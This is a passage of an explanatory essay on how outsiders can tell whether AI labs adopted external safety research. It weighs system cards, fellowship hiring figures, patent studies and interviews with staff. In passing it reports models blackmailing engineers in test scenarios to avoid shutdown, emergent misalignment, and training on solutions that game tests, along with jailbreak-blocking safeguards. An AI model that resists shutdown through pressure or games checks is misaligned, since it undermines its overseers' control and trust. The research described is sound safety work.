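# Evidence of research influence on AI labs beyond public documents

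## What does it mean for a lab to take up outside research, and why can its documents be silent?

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These companies employ their own safety researchers, but a good deal of safety research starts in universities, non-profit groups, government institutes and short fellowships. "Outside research" here means safety work begun by people who were not lab employees at the time. It includes the work of fellows whom a lab mentors or pays, so the boundary between outside and internal research is not sharp.

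Outside researchers and their funders often want to know whether a lab used their work. They would naturally look first in the system card, which a lab publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is about 210 pages long. It covers dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, misuse, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and the model's apparent welfare. The section on training data and process takes up about half a page, most of it about data and the company's web crawler. One sentence mentions "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" towards the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. The section names no alignment method, so a researcher who had invented one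 could not tell from it whether Anthropic had used it.

### Degrees of uptake

"Did the lab use it?" sounds like a yes-or-no question, but there are many stopping points between a paper and a product. Uptake means a lab's use of a research result in its own evaluation, training, deployment or decisions. The steps run roughly in this order:

1. Staff know the result. Somebody at the lab has read the paper or heard the talk.
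2. Staff discuss it as something that might matter for their own work.
3. Staff try it, perhaps on a small model or in a side experiment.
4. The lab uses it in evaluation, to test models that it means to release.
5. The lab uses it in training or deployment, where it shapes what customers get.
6. The lab keeps using it, in one model after another.

Knowing about a result, discussing it and trying it are only steps towards uptake unless they lead to a decision, such as a team dropping a plan because of a paper it read.

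Public policy researchers have used ladders like this for decades. In *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001) asked Canadian social scientists what had happened to their research from the previous five years. The ladder had six rungs, from sending results to practitioners, through practitioners reading and citing them, to practical application. Of 1,229 scholars, 412 (33%) reached the top rung, while 361 (29%) had not sent their results to anyone who might use them. The scholars assessed their own research, and an answer of "sometimes" counted as success, so the 33% figure is probably too high.

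In that survey, personal and institutional contact between researchers and users made it more likely that users received results and read them, but it made no measurable difference higher up the ladder. Canadian social science in 1998 is very different from an AI lab, but the finding is a reason not to assume that a lab uses a method just because its inventor has friends there.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with models that sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid a shutdown. The team first trained the model on scenarios built like the test. Training on transcripts in which the model simply behaved well cut the rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the model also gave its ethical reasons in the transcripts, the rate fell to about 3%. But training so close to the test risked fixing the symptom without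 fixing the underlying problem. A quite different dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, worked as well with far less text.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on the test-like scenarios. Someone who knew about Sonnet 4.5's training would have been wrong to assume that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 the same way.

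### To decide, to think, to justify

The ladder measures how far a result travels. Carol Weiss, who spent years studying how the US government used social science, also asked what officials wanted research for. AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* lists seven meanings of research use. The distinction that best applies to AI labs is between using research to make a decision, to change how people think, and to justify a decision already made.

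When most people talk about research having an impact, they mean that it influenced a decision. Weiss thought this was rare because it requires a well-defined choice, people with the authority to make it, and clear findings that reach them while they are still choosing and don't conflict with any strong interests. Most studies, she wrote, "come and go without leaving any discernible mark" on policy.

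The blackmail research clearly influenced an AI lab. Testing exposed the failure, and Kutasov and colleagues traced much of it to Claude 4 having learned to avoid harm almost entirely in chat environments without tools. Anthropic then changed its safety training. This influence is unusually easy to trace because one company ran the study, made the decision and documented the connection, a record that outside research seldom has.

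Changing how people think is slower and harder to see. Weiss called this enlightenment and believed that most social research has its effect this way, through concepts that gradually shape how officials see a problem. Carrie Conaway quotes an earlier article in which Weiss observed that officials use research mostly "to orient themselves to problems".

Emergent misalignment is an AI example of conceptual influence. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts how an outside team trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The finding gave people a name for the worry that teaching a model one narrow bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, though a lab could not know from the finding alone what to do. By October 2025 the name was in use close to a lab. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers,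 Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), which has two Anthropic employees among its authors, grouped earlier work under the heading "Emergent misalignment prevention". This evidence is modest, as it usually is for conceptual influence.

Research can also serve as ammunition. Weiss described decision-makers who have already taken a stand and look for studies that support it, and agencies that ally themselves with well-known researchers for the prestige. Anthropic's September 2026 system card may contain an AI case. In it, the company judges that the risk from its model speeding up AI research remains low, and adds that outside tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, were consistent with this. The wording leaves open whether Anthropic cited the tests to support a conclusion it had already reached or used them to reach it. Anthropic's statement in the card that outside evaluators' input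 contributes to its risk judgements and launch decisions supports the second reading.

### Three claims that look like one

Landry and colleagues define the decision-making kind of use strictly: a single study leads people to a decision that they would not have made otherwise. That definition bundles together three claims, which are worth prising apart:

- The lab does X.
- The lab got X from this research.
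- The lab would not have done X without this research.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it. The last describes counterfactual influence, the difference the research made compared with what the lab would have done anyway. That difference can be one of timing, as when research leads a lab to adopt a safeguard a year earlier, even if the lab would have adopted it eventually.

A technique called inoculation prompting illustrates how much the claims can differ. It is meant for training data that teaches something useful and something unwanted at once, such as solutions to programming exercises that pass the given tests without solving the problem. The trainer adds an instruction to each exercise that explicitly asks the model to cheat. After training, the trainer removes the instruction, and the model cheats less than if it had been trained on the same data without the instruction.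 The proposed explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the cheating, so training puts less pressure on the model to make cheating a general habit.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters, together with an instruction to always speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English, often still in capitals.

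Dubiński and colleagues state that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in production training, citing a 2025 paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues.

It is less clear where Anthropic got inoculation prompting. In October 2025, two teams published papers on the technique under the same main title. Daniel Tan's team worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group not backed by a frontier lab. Wichers and colleagues wrote the other paper through the Anthropic Fellows Program, with Anthropic employees as advisers. Their acknowledgements say that they "discovered we were testing the same idea" as Tan's team, and that Tan suggested the name. If an Anthropic document uses that name, it is therefore weaker evidence that the method came from Tan's team than it seems, because the company's training staff may have learned the method from their own colleagues.

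This is close to independent discovery, in which a lab reaches an idea by itself and its practice resembles outside work without deriving from it, though fellows are not quite the lab and independence is a matter of degree. Both teams knew that the original emergent misalignment experiments showed no broad misbehaviour when the training prompts explained that the user wanted insecure code for educational purposes. Tan was a co-author of that earlier work. His team's paper also thanks Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic advisers on the rival paper, for feedback, so the two groups were in touch before they published. None of this suggests copying. People who read the same papers and face the same problem will sometimes have the same idea at about the same time, and an outsider who sees only the lab's practice can't tell that apart from borrowing.

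Anthropic would very likely have used the technique without Tan's paper, since some of its own staff were already advising on the same idea. It might also have used the technique without the fellows' paper, because it could still have read Tan's. Each paper looks dispensable as long as the other exists, even if the lab would have been slower had neither existed.

Uncertainty also grows with each step of the inference. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reader is 90% sure that a lab uses a method, thinks it 60% likely that a lab using the method got it from a certain paper, and thinks it 50% likely that a lab that got it there would not have found it otherwise. A funder would ask whether the paper made the difference, and the chance that it did is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 27%.

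### Why a method in use may go unmentioned

Academic authors have to cite what they build on, or referees complain, but the staff who write a system card have no such duty. When Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it left out a contribution by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, to one of the biological-risk evaluations. Anthropic added the credit two days later, according to the changelog in the *System Card* (2026). During those two days, a reader who assumed the card credited every contributor would have wrongly concluded that CAIS had not contributed. Some other omissions have probably gone unnoticed.

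Legally required disclosures don't necessarily show whether a lab used outside research. OpenAI's public summary of training content for GPT-6 Astra, written for the EU's AI Act, gives the size and general type of the data, such as text, images and source code. These details don't show who thought of a training method.

A lot of the silence is probably because much of what goes into a model is routine engineering that nobody thinks is worth a paper. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the better alignment of recent Claude models to the methods they describe and also to "a number of more prosaic improvements" to data, training environments and rewards, which they don't describe further. Those improvements could include an outside researcher's tip about cleaning a dataset, which might go unmentioned for years. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra is similarly general. It mentions alignment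 improvements ranging from the make-up of the pre-training data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, a description that would fit dozens of methods.

Write-ups can also come late. *Teaching Claude Why*, which covers methods behind models since Claude Opus 4.5, appeared in May 2026, when two Claude 4.6 models already existed. Labs also keep some things secret for commercial or security reasons. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters, architecture, training data or training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

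### How much silence should count

Silence is still evidence, just not very much of it. The likelihood ratio gives a way to put a number on "not very much". Call any observation that someone offers as evidence of uptake a sign. Its likelihood ratio is

**likelihood ratio = P(sign, if uptake happened) ÷ P(sign, if uptake did not happen)**

where P stands for probability. A ratio above 1 should raise a reader's belief in uptake, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the observation is worthless for the purpose, however striking it may be. To apply the ratio, turn the starting belief into odds (the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false) and multiply:

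**new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

Suppose, using made-up figures, that labs name 30% of the methods they use and never name a method they don't use. The chance that a lab's documents don't mention a certain method is then 70% if the lab uses it and 100% if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio of silence is 0.7. A reader who began with a 50% probability that the lab uses the method had odds of 1 to 1. After searching every page and finding no mention, the reader should have odds of 0.7 to 1. That is a probability of 0.7 ÷ 1.7, or about 41%, which is about nine percentage points lower than before.

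This result depends on that 30%. If labs named 90% of what they use, silence would have a ratio of 0.1, and the same reader would drop to about 9%. The rate surely differs from one part of a document to another. Anthropic's half page on training is unlikely to name a particular method, but its evaluation chapters list dozens of outside benchmarks and often name the groups that ran tests for the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, for example, reports findings by Eleos AI Research. If a lab named 80% of the outside tests it used (again an invented figure), a reader who started at 50% would drop to about 17% on finding that a test wasn't mentioned. A system card's silence should therefore discourage someone who built a safety test more than someone who invented a training method.

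The assumption that labs never name methods they don't use also holds well enough only for statements that a method went into a released model. It fails for mere mentions, because labs publish experiments on many methods that are never used outside the research team. The calculation also covers only whether the lab does X. A system card that explicitly named the method would settle that question, but might not show where the lab got the method.

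## What does it show when a lab hires the researcher?

When a lab's documents don't mention a piece of research, outsiders often look at whether the lab hired the researcher. Hires are easy to see because researchers tend to announce new jobs, and it seems natural to infer that the lab liked the work of someone it hired. An employee also has better access than a researcher who only has friends at the lab. She can write some of the code and attend the meetings where colleagues plan the next model.

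A lab can hire a good safety researcher for reasons unrelated to adopting what she invented. Two fellowships that bring outsiders into contact with lab staff publish figures on where their fellows go afterward, so they are a good place to test whether a hire is evidence of influence.

### How the fellowships work

The Anthropic Fellows Program funds people from outside the company to do safety research under its staff. Anthropic launched it as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. Fellows would spend six months on research areas the company had picked, and each would aim to produce a paper as first or joint first author. More than 200 people have now taken part, and the fellowship now lasts four months. Mentors pitch project ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with the mentor. Anthropic reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship,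 including Petri, a tool for testing models.

Fellows are not Anthropic employees, and they mostly work with open models and public interfaces rather than the company's internal systems. If Anthropic wants to use a fellow's method in its own training, someone probably has to rebuild it in those systems.

MATS is an independent non-profit programme with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, government institutes and smaller research groups. Its summer 2026 round had 120 fellows and 100 mentors and ran for 10 to 12 weeks, with a funded extension of 6 to 12 months for some. Several mentors, many of them from Anthropic, share one large group that MATS calls the "megastream". Anthropic opens it with a session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows can also pitch ideas, and they spend about a week trying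 projects out. Whoever pitched the chosen project then becomes its main mentor and makes the final decisions on key milestones. People from this group often go on to work at Anthropic, Redwood or OpenAI.

In a project like that, the mentor works at the lab and knows the result before anyone outside the project does. Lab staff have already taken the early steps towards uptake, hearing of the result and discussing it, before the lab considers hiring the fellow. The lab can also use the method without hiring the fellow, because the mentor can introduce it there.

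### Where the fellows go

Anthropic published three different hiring figures in 2026. In an advertisement with a January deadline, it said that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received a full-time offer. On 1 May, Anthropic (2026) put the share with offers at 25–50%. By the autumn, it said that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company to work full-time on AI safety.

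The "over 40%" figure counts people who received offers and the "over 35%" figure counts people who took safety jobs, so the difference between them doesn't show a decline. Some people turn an offer down, and some may accept one for a job outside safety. If 45 people in a cohort of 100 received offers and 37 of them took safety jobs, both figures would be true. The figures also cover different groups, because "previous cohorts" included fewer fellows in January than in the autumn. The range of 25–50% presumably runs from the cohort with the lowest rate to the one with the highest. In May Anthropic was also widening the programme to subjects such as reinforcement learning and economics, so later figures may mix safety researchers with other people.

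The publication figures changed in a similar way. According to the January advertisement, over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. In May the same 80% figure referred to "one of our earlier cohorts", and in autumn the figure for all fellows was 65%. Some recent fellows have probably not finished writing their papers yet.

MATS has a longer record. In October 2024 it published a survey of alumni from its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers. So more than a third of those working on alignment had no employer in the field.

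The 72 replies were 46% of the alumni, which implies about 157 alumni (72 ÷ 0.46), of whom about 85 didn't answer. About 56 people said they worked on alignment. The true share was therefore between 36% (56 of 157), if none of the 85 did, and 90% (141 of 157), if all of them did. The same calculation for people with a job or internship gives a range from 22% to 76%. Neither extreme is likely, and the true alignment share may well be below the 78% found among those who replied, since people whose careers are going well are usually more willing to fill in a survey about them.

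Three alumni told MATS that they worked on AI capabilities, or making models more powerful. Two of them worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text, though one described the job as "alignment and pretraining". Both had backgrounds in safety research, but their jobs may not have been safety work, so a count of safety researchers hired by frontier labs could wrongly include them. MATS corrected the part of its post about these three alumni after publication. Two of the three had replied too late to be included in the statistics, which put capabilities work at only 1.4% of replies.

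Getting into a frontier lab was hard in 2024. Most of the 36 fellows who stayed for the MATS extension between April and July that year hoped to join one. When MATS followed up about five months later, 18 replied, and it found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and done so. One person had joined a lab, in a technical role outside safety.

The newer figures appear higher. In early 2026 MATS said about 80% of its alumni were working directly in AI safety or security, and another version of the announcement specified that this counted alumni who had graduated before 2025. After applications for its winter 2027 round had closed, MATS gave the figure as 75%, this time counting everyone from before 2026. The five-point drop could mean that the job market had tightened, or just that the 2025 graduates had had less time to find work. These headline figures come without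 a response rate, so nobody can calculate bounds like those for 2024. They also combine frontier labs with non-profits and other employers, and even a perfect count of lab hires would not show what the labs did with anyone's research.

### Why a lab might want someone

Sometimes a lab hires a researcher because it wants to use her method. She knows which settings matter and which failed experiments were left out of the paper. If the lab has to rebuild the method on its own systems, she is the obvious person to do it. Such a hire is evidence that the lab is using the method, or at least intends to try it.

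Labs probably hire researchers more often for their general skill than for the particular research they have done. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an early 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd described his team's interviews with 31 leaders and hiring managers at organisations that work on AI safety. They mostly wanted what he calls "iterators", people with good research judgement who advance an existing line of work by running experiments. Very few, he said, wanted to hire "ideas guys". People who are good at inventing whole research directions tend to be running organisations already. Kidd also said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. A team growing that fast needs many capable people, whatever they worked on before.

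Anthropic's recruitment pages fit this account. The company tells applicants that it cares much more about their ability to do research than about credentials, and that strong performance in the programme may indicate a good fit for a permanent job, so a fellowship is partly a four-month work trial. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 of the 123 respondents mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These are ordinary reasons for getting a job, though the figures reflect only the impressions of alumni who chose to reply.

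A lab may also have chosen the research direction before the fellow arrived. Suppose an Anthropic researcher pitches a project, a fellow carries it out, and Anthropic then hires the fellow to continue it. The hire makes it more likely that Anthropic uses the method, but not that the idea came from outside. The fellows who worked on inoculation prompting had Anthropic advisers, so an outsider could not tell from a job at the company whose idea it was.

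In practice these reasons overlap. Nina Panickssery was a MATS fellow in the summer of 2023 under Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic. According to MATS, the fellowship led to a prize-winning paper on steering Llama 2, an open model, by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity as it runs. She then joined Anthropic as a research scientist, and by January 2026 Anthropic listed her as a possible mentor for its own fellows. Anthropic may have hired her for the steering method, for her ability to write a paper that good, or because it needed more people for work that Hubinger's team had already planned. Outsiders can't tell which from her career history.

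### How far a hire should move a reader

Suppose, with made-up figures, that a lab hires 50% of the fellows whose method it has used and 40% of the other fellows. The likelihood ratio is then 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25, for a hire and 50 ÷ 60, or about 0.83, for no hire, so both outcomes are weak evidence about whether the lab used a fellow's method. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the lab used a certain fellow's method should raise that to about 24% on learning that the lab hired the fellow, or lower it to about 17% on learning that it did not.

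The published hiring rates limit how much difference it would make to raise the 50% figure, on the grounds that a lab would try to keep anyone whose method it used. Suppose a lab hires 35 of 100 fellows, roughly in line with Anthropic's autumn figure, and that these include all 10 fellows whose methods it uses. It has then hired 25 people without using their methods. An outsider who knows only that a fellow was hired should raise the chance of uptake from 10% to 10 in 35, or 29% (a likelihood ratio of 3.6). The hire is still more likely than not to have had some other reason.

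A hire can be stronger evidence of a researcher's influence when the lab hires few of the candidates. A lab that took one fellow in 50 could in principle be taking only those whose methods it wanted. But a rare hire doesn't necessarily show influence. The only respondent from the 2024 extension who is known to have joined a frontier lab did not go there to work on safety.

### What inventors bring to a new employer

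Innovation researchers have asked the same question about inventors who change firms, and they have a public record of patents, which AI researchers lack. Patents cite earlier patents, so they can count how often a firm builds on an inventor's earlier work before and after it hires her.

In *Recruiting for Ideas*, Singh and Agrawal (2010) selected 3,976 US patents, applied for between 1981 and 1990, that each had a single inventor who later moved to another firm. They paired each one with a patent from the same year and technology class whose inventor had not moved. Then they counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent in the pair over 12 years.

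| Average citations per patent per year, from the hiring firm | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Patents of inventors who moved | 0.0140 | 0.0396 |
| Matched patents of inventors who stayed | 0.0051 | 0.0061 |

Citations to the recruits' patents rose by 0.0256 a year, and citations to the matched patents by 0.0010. The second figure is an estimate of how much the firm's interest in that technology was growing anyway, so the difference-in-differences method subtracts it, leaving 0.0246. With finer adjustments for each patent's age, the year and each patent's usual citation rate, the increase was 0.0283. That is 202% of the rate before the move, which means firms roughly tripled their use of a recruit's earlier inventions. *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011), the version published in *Management Science*, gives an estimate of 219%.

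The "before" column matters as much as the increase, because it shows that hiring firms were already citing the future recruits' patents 2.7 times as often as the matched ones, years before anyone moved. They were hiring people whose work interested them. A study that compared the two groups only after the move, as earlier studies did, would have put the increase at 484% and attributed to the hire a good deal of interest that came before it. The same mistake is possible with AI labs, so the first thing to check is whether the lab was using the method before its inventor arrived.

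Singh and Agrawal then asked who at the new firm made the citations. They used a smaller sample of 2,543 recruits' patents with closer matches, chosen so that the firm had cited both patents in a pair about equally before the move. The increase in citations was almost the same as in the larger sample. The recruit's own new patents accounted for 46% of it, people who had patented with her before for 22%, and everyone else at the firm for the remaining 32%.

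The recruit's share of the firm's citations to her earlier patents barely shrank over time, though one would expect it to as her colleagues learned from her. Even eight years after the move, more than a third of those citations were still her own. Much of what looks like a firm learning from a new employee is the employee continuing her own work at the new firm.

This evidence comes only from patents, and patent examiners add some of the citations. Firms also don't hire at random. A firm could start using an idea independently in the same year it happened to hire the inventor, so Singh and Agrawal prefer to say that hiring "facilitates" the use of ideas rather than causes it. They could also only follow inventors who kept patenting. Someone who became a manager and spent her time teaching others would be missing from the sample, along with some of the spread to colleagues. We can't easily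 know how well the proportions carry over to AI labs. A method that is already in a public paper, perhaps with code, should be easier for colleagues to pick up than the know-how behind a 1980s patent, so the inventor's own share could be smaller. But a lab in a hurry may assign a recruit to something quite different in her first week.

For a reader who wants to know only whether the firm uses the idea, not why, the relevant comparison is the simple one after the move. Hiring firms cited recruits' patents about six and a half times as often as the matched patents, which makes a hire look like far better evidence than a ratio of 1.25 would suggest. Much of the gap between those ratios comes from the comparison groups. The matched inventors merely worked in the same broad field, whereas fellows who don't get a job at Anthropic have still spent months working on its questions with its staff,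 so its use of their work is less surprising. Hiring a university researcher with no previous connection to the lab is therefore probably stronger evidence than hiring a fellow. Even so, the hiring firms made only about four citations a year for every 100 of their recruits' patents, a low rate even after tripling.

### What would make a hire informative

The recruit's role is the easiest thing to find out, though job titles seldom help. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey was about to join Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", a title that could cover almost any technical work, but added that the job was in Hubinger's team, working on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the problem. That ties the hire to a line of research, though not to a particular method. If a lab assigns 30% of the fellows whose method it has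 used to the team responsible for that kind of method, but only 5% of the others (invented figures again), then finding a recruit on that team has a likelihood ratio of 6, and the reader who started at 20% should go up to 60%. A job in pretraining would be weak evidence that the lab had adopted the recruit's work on, say, detecting deception.

It also helps to know whether the recruit kept working on the same method. If she publishes a follow-up from inside the lab, using the lab's own models, then someone there has agreed to commit staff time and computing power to it. Panickssery's biography says only that she later mentored language-model alignment projects, which is too broad to show whether she continued working on steering at the lab. Even when a recruit does continue, the patent results are a reason to be careful. A method that only its inventor uses may be no further along than a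 side experiment, and the lab may stop using it when she leaves.

The best sign of influence is use of the method by colleagues who did not invent it. Singh and Agrawal's test for this is easy to copy. A reviewer can take the lab's later papers and code, exclude everything by the recruit and her past co-authors, and check whether the method still appears. For a former fellow, the mentor's work should be excluded too. In the patent data, excluding work by the recruit and her past co-authors would have removed about two-thirds of the apparent effect, so the evidence in many promising cases will probably look weaker after this check.

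Occasionally a lab says outright that it uses a researcher's work. One Anthropic fellow developed a way of responding quickly to new jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The technique needs only a handful of examples to block a whole class of attacks. Anthropic calls this work a key component of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards, the stricter protections it uses for models that might help someone make weapons capable of mass casualties. Such protections take a team to build and run, so people other than the fellow were evidently using the method. The statement comes from a page that recruits new fellows, where a company will pick its best example, but it is specific about what the method does and where Anthropic used it. Anthropic doesn't say there whether it hired the fellow, but that hardly affects the evidence that it adopted the work.

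## What can lab staff tell an interviewer?

If a hire leaves open whether a lab uses someone's method, an interviewer can ask the people who work there. Innovation researchers were already surveying companies about their use of academic research in the 1980s. Their surveys are a good guide to what people inside a company can report and how much their answers depend on the wording of the question.

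### Asking firms which research they used

Mansfield (1991), in *Academic research and industrial innovation*, surveyed a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven manufacturing industries. He asked their chairmen what share of the products and processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 "could not have been developed (without substantial delay)" in the absence of recent academic research. "Recent" meant within 15 years of the product's introduction, and a "substantial delay" was a year or more. The answers often came from the top research executives, who relied partly on detailed data from staff lower down.

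The answer was about 11% of products and 9% of processes. Drug firms gave the highest figures, 27% and 29%, and oil firms the lowest, 1% for both. Academic research had given "very substantial aid" to another 8% of products and 6% of processes. The firms could have developed these without it, but only at much greater expense. Mansfield (1998) later collected similar data from 77 firms for 1986 to 1994.

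Mansfield's question was hard to answer because it asked about counterfactual influence. An executive knows when her firm launched a drug, but nobody can observe what the firm would have done without academic research. The firms told Mansfield that these innovations would have taken at least nine years longer on average without the academic work, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that. He admitted that industrial or government researchers might have supplied the same knowledge, though the firms thought this extremely unlikely. The firms were also judging academic research as a whole, which is easier than judging whether they needed one particular paper.

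*Links and Impacts* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2002) used a survey with an easier question. In 1994, Carnegie Mellon University surveyed managers of industrial research labs about their work over the previous three years. According to *Lens or Prism?* (Roach and Cohen, 2012), each manager estimated the share of the lab's projects that had used public research (research from universities, government labs and similar institutions) by choosing one of five bands, from "less than 10%" to "greater than 90%".

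*Survey Results on the Influence of University Research on Industrial R&D* (Walsh, 2001), a talk about the results, reports 1,267 responses. Managers estimated the share of their lab's projects that used public research, and the figures were 29% for research findings, 22% for new instruments and techniques, and 8% for prototypes. Walsh described the 29% as a share of US manufacturing, but it is probably an average of the managers' estimates. Only 51.7% of the labs reported using public research at all. The 29% is much higher than Mansfield's 11%. The firms and years differ, but a good part of the gap is probably due to the wording, since many projects that use a research finding could have been done without it.

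Public research helped firms complete existing projects about as often as it suggested new ones. *Impact of Public Research Pervasive Across Manufacturing Sector*, a press release from the journal's publisher (INFORMS, 2002), reports that 90% of the managers listed customers as a source of new project ideas and 74% listed their firm's own manufacturing operations. An interviewer who asks only where a project came from will therefore miss a lot of research that helped the project later. The managers ranked publications first among the channels through which research reached them, informal conversations with academics second, and hiring well down the list.

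Roach and Cohen compared the managers' answers with the citations in their firms' patents. The two measures correlated fairly well across industries (0.51 to 0.87, depending on how citations were counted) but only weakly across individual firms (0.14 to 0.23). Both showed that biotechnology draws on public research more than most industries do, but they often differed on which firms did, and that is the kind of question people ask about AI labs.

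Some of the disagreement comes from gaps in what patents cite. Managers who relied on consulting by academics, or on joint research with them, reported using more public research, but their patents didn't cite more of it. This is the best argument for interviews, because staff can describe a conversation that nobody wrote down. But Roach and Cohen don't claim that the managers' answers are more accurate overall. A manager may misremember, may not know where the lab's knowledge came from, or may give the answer that sounds best.

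### What AI staff have said

AI researchers have given many interviews, but usually not about how research influences AI labs. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025 about the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research. Seven worked at frontier labs and four used to. The rest came mostly from universities and other companies. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Participants were anonymous by default, could skip any question, and could review their quotations before publication.

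None of the 14 main questions was about which outside research the participants used, but two of the current lab staff brought up a measure of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. The non-profit METR had published it about five months earlier. One said they assumed METR's trend was roughly right "for my own planning purposes" and could use it to predict when agents would manage a 40-hour task and "put it on a calendar".

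This is good evidence that METR's work had changed how some people inside labs think, which Weiss called enlightenment. The interviewers had asked about milestones, so a well-known measure of progress was a natural thing to mention, but their list of questions didn't include METR, so the participants were not just agreeing with a suggestion. It is much weaker evidence that a lab made any decision because of METR, since one researcher's private planning is very different from a company's.

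Anonymity limits what a reader can learn from such remarks. Field and colleagues list all seven current lab staff as research scientists at a "Frontier AI Company", a term that covers five companies in their study, so the two who mentioned METR could be on the same team or work for rivals. A reader can still use the remarks to learn how lab researchers think about automation, but not to find out whether OpenAI uses a certain safety test. Naming the company would make the remarks more useful but put the participant at risk, because if only four people there work on that kind of test, their manager could probably guess who had talked.

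Similarly, people may speak more freely if they can review their quotations and take details back, but a date or a project name is often what someone else would need to check the story. Field and colleagues also let participants choose to be named, and someone who only wants to say that a published paper was useful might be happy to agree.

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, came closer to the question of uptake. In the summer of 2024 they interviewed 12 people who test systems built on language models for representational harms, such as stereotyping a social group or ignoring its existence. Half worked at big technology companies, and most of the others at AI start-ups or large companies outside technology. The interviewees knew of many public datasets, benchmarks and tools for measuring these harms,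 but no more than two of them used any given one. Five said they couldn't use any public tool because none was useful enough for their purposes.

One interviewee had examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias and found that many of the examples merely contained words about gender. Others needed tests for workplace software and could find only tests for general chat. Half of the interviewees were uneasy about public tests of any kind because a model may have seen the questions in training.

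Some interviewees also described using public benchmarks in ways that leave almost no trace. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier and shorter account of the same interviews, mentions people who found a suitable public benchmark but used it only as inspiration for a new internal one. One participant's team made its own version of a dataset it wasn't allowed to use. A search for the benchmark's name in all of these companies' documents and code could find nothing, even though the benchmark had shaped how they tested their systems.

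People who build benchmarks often know no more than other outsiders about whether anyone uses them. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One had posted a benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but didn't know if anyone had adopted it. Even the two who had tailored or piloted their benchmarks with clients were unsure about wider use.

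Four of the five worked in industry, where the safety evaluations they described relied on red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and user feedback, not published benchmarks. This may not conflict with Anthropic's system cards, which list dozens of outside benchmarks, because a company can run a public benchmark and publish the score while basing its decisions on internal tests. One of the developers thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Staff can sometimes tell an interviewer which benchmarks a company acts on and which it only displays, which is hard to work out from documents alone. Still, these are only five people, they worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, and Li and colleagues don't name the developers' employers. Their experience may be a poor guide to how a frontier lab tests whether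 a model can help with biological weapons.

All of these studies had trouble finding people who would talk. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. Harvey and colleagues sent cold emails to 73 people and got one interview, so they relied on professional contacts, social media and recommendations for the rest. Many people refused because of non-disclosure agreements or other confidentiality concerns, and some participants declined to answer certain questions for the same reason. Harvey and colleagues think their 12 interviewees had probably run into more trouble than usual with public tools, and they warn against using the interviews to estimate how common such trouble is.

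Mansfield, by contrast, got data from every firm in his sample, though sometimes only "after considerable discussion and negotiation". Asking the firms themselves must have helped, because an executive who answers for the company can decide what to reveal, whereas an employee who answers alone may be breaking a promise.

### Anonymous surveys and official answers

An anonymous survey can reach staff who would not agree to an interview, but it has to rule out people who falsely claim to work at a lab. The simplest check would be to email respondents at their work address, but their employer may be able to read those emails. AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, has designed a survey that avoids this risk. It is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and covers how they raise concerns about risks and what stops them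 from doing so.

AIWI describes four checks:

- It recruits through selected channels, so the route by which someone reached the survey gives a first indication of who they are.
- It looks at how people complete the survey, including odd ways of moving between the pages.
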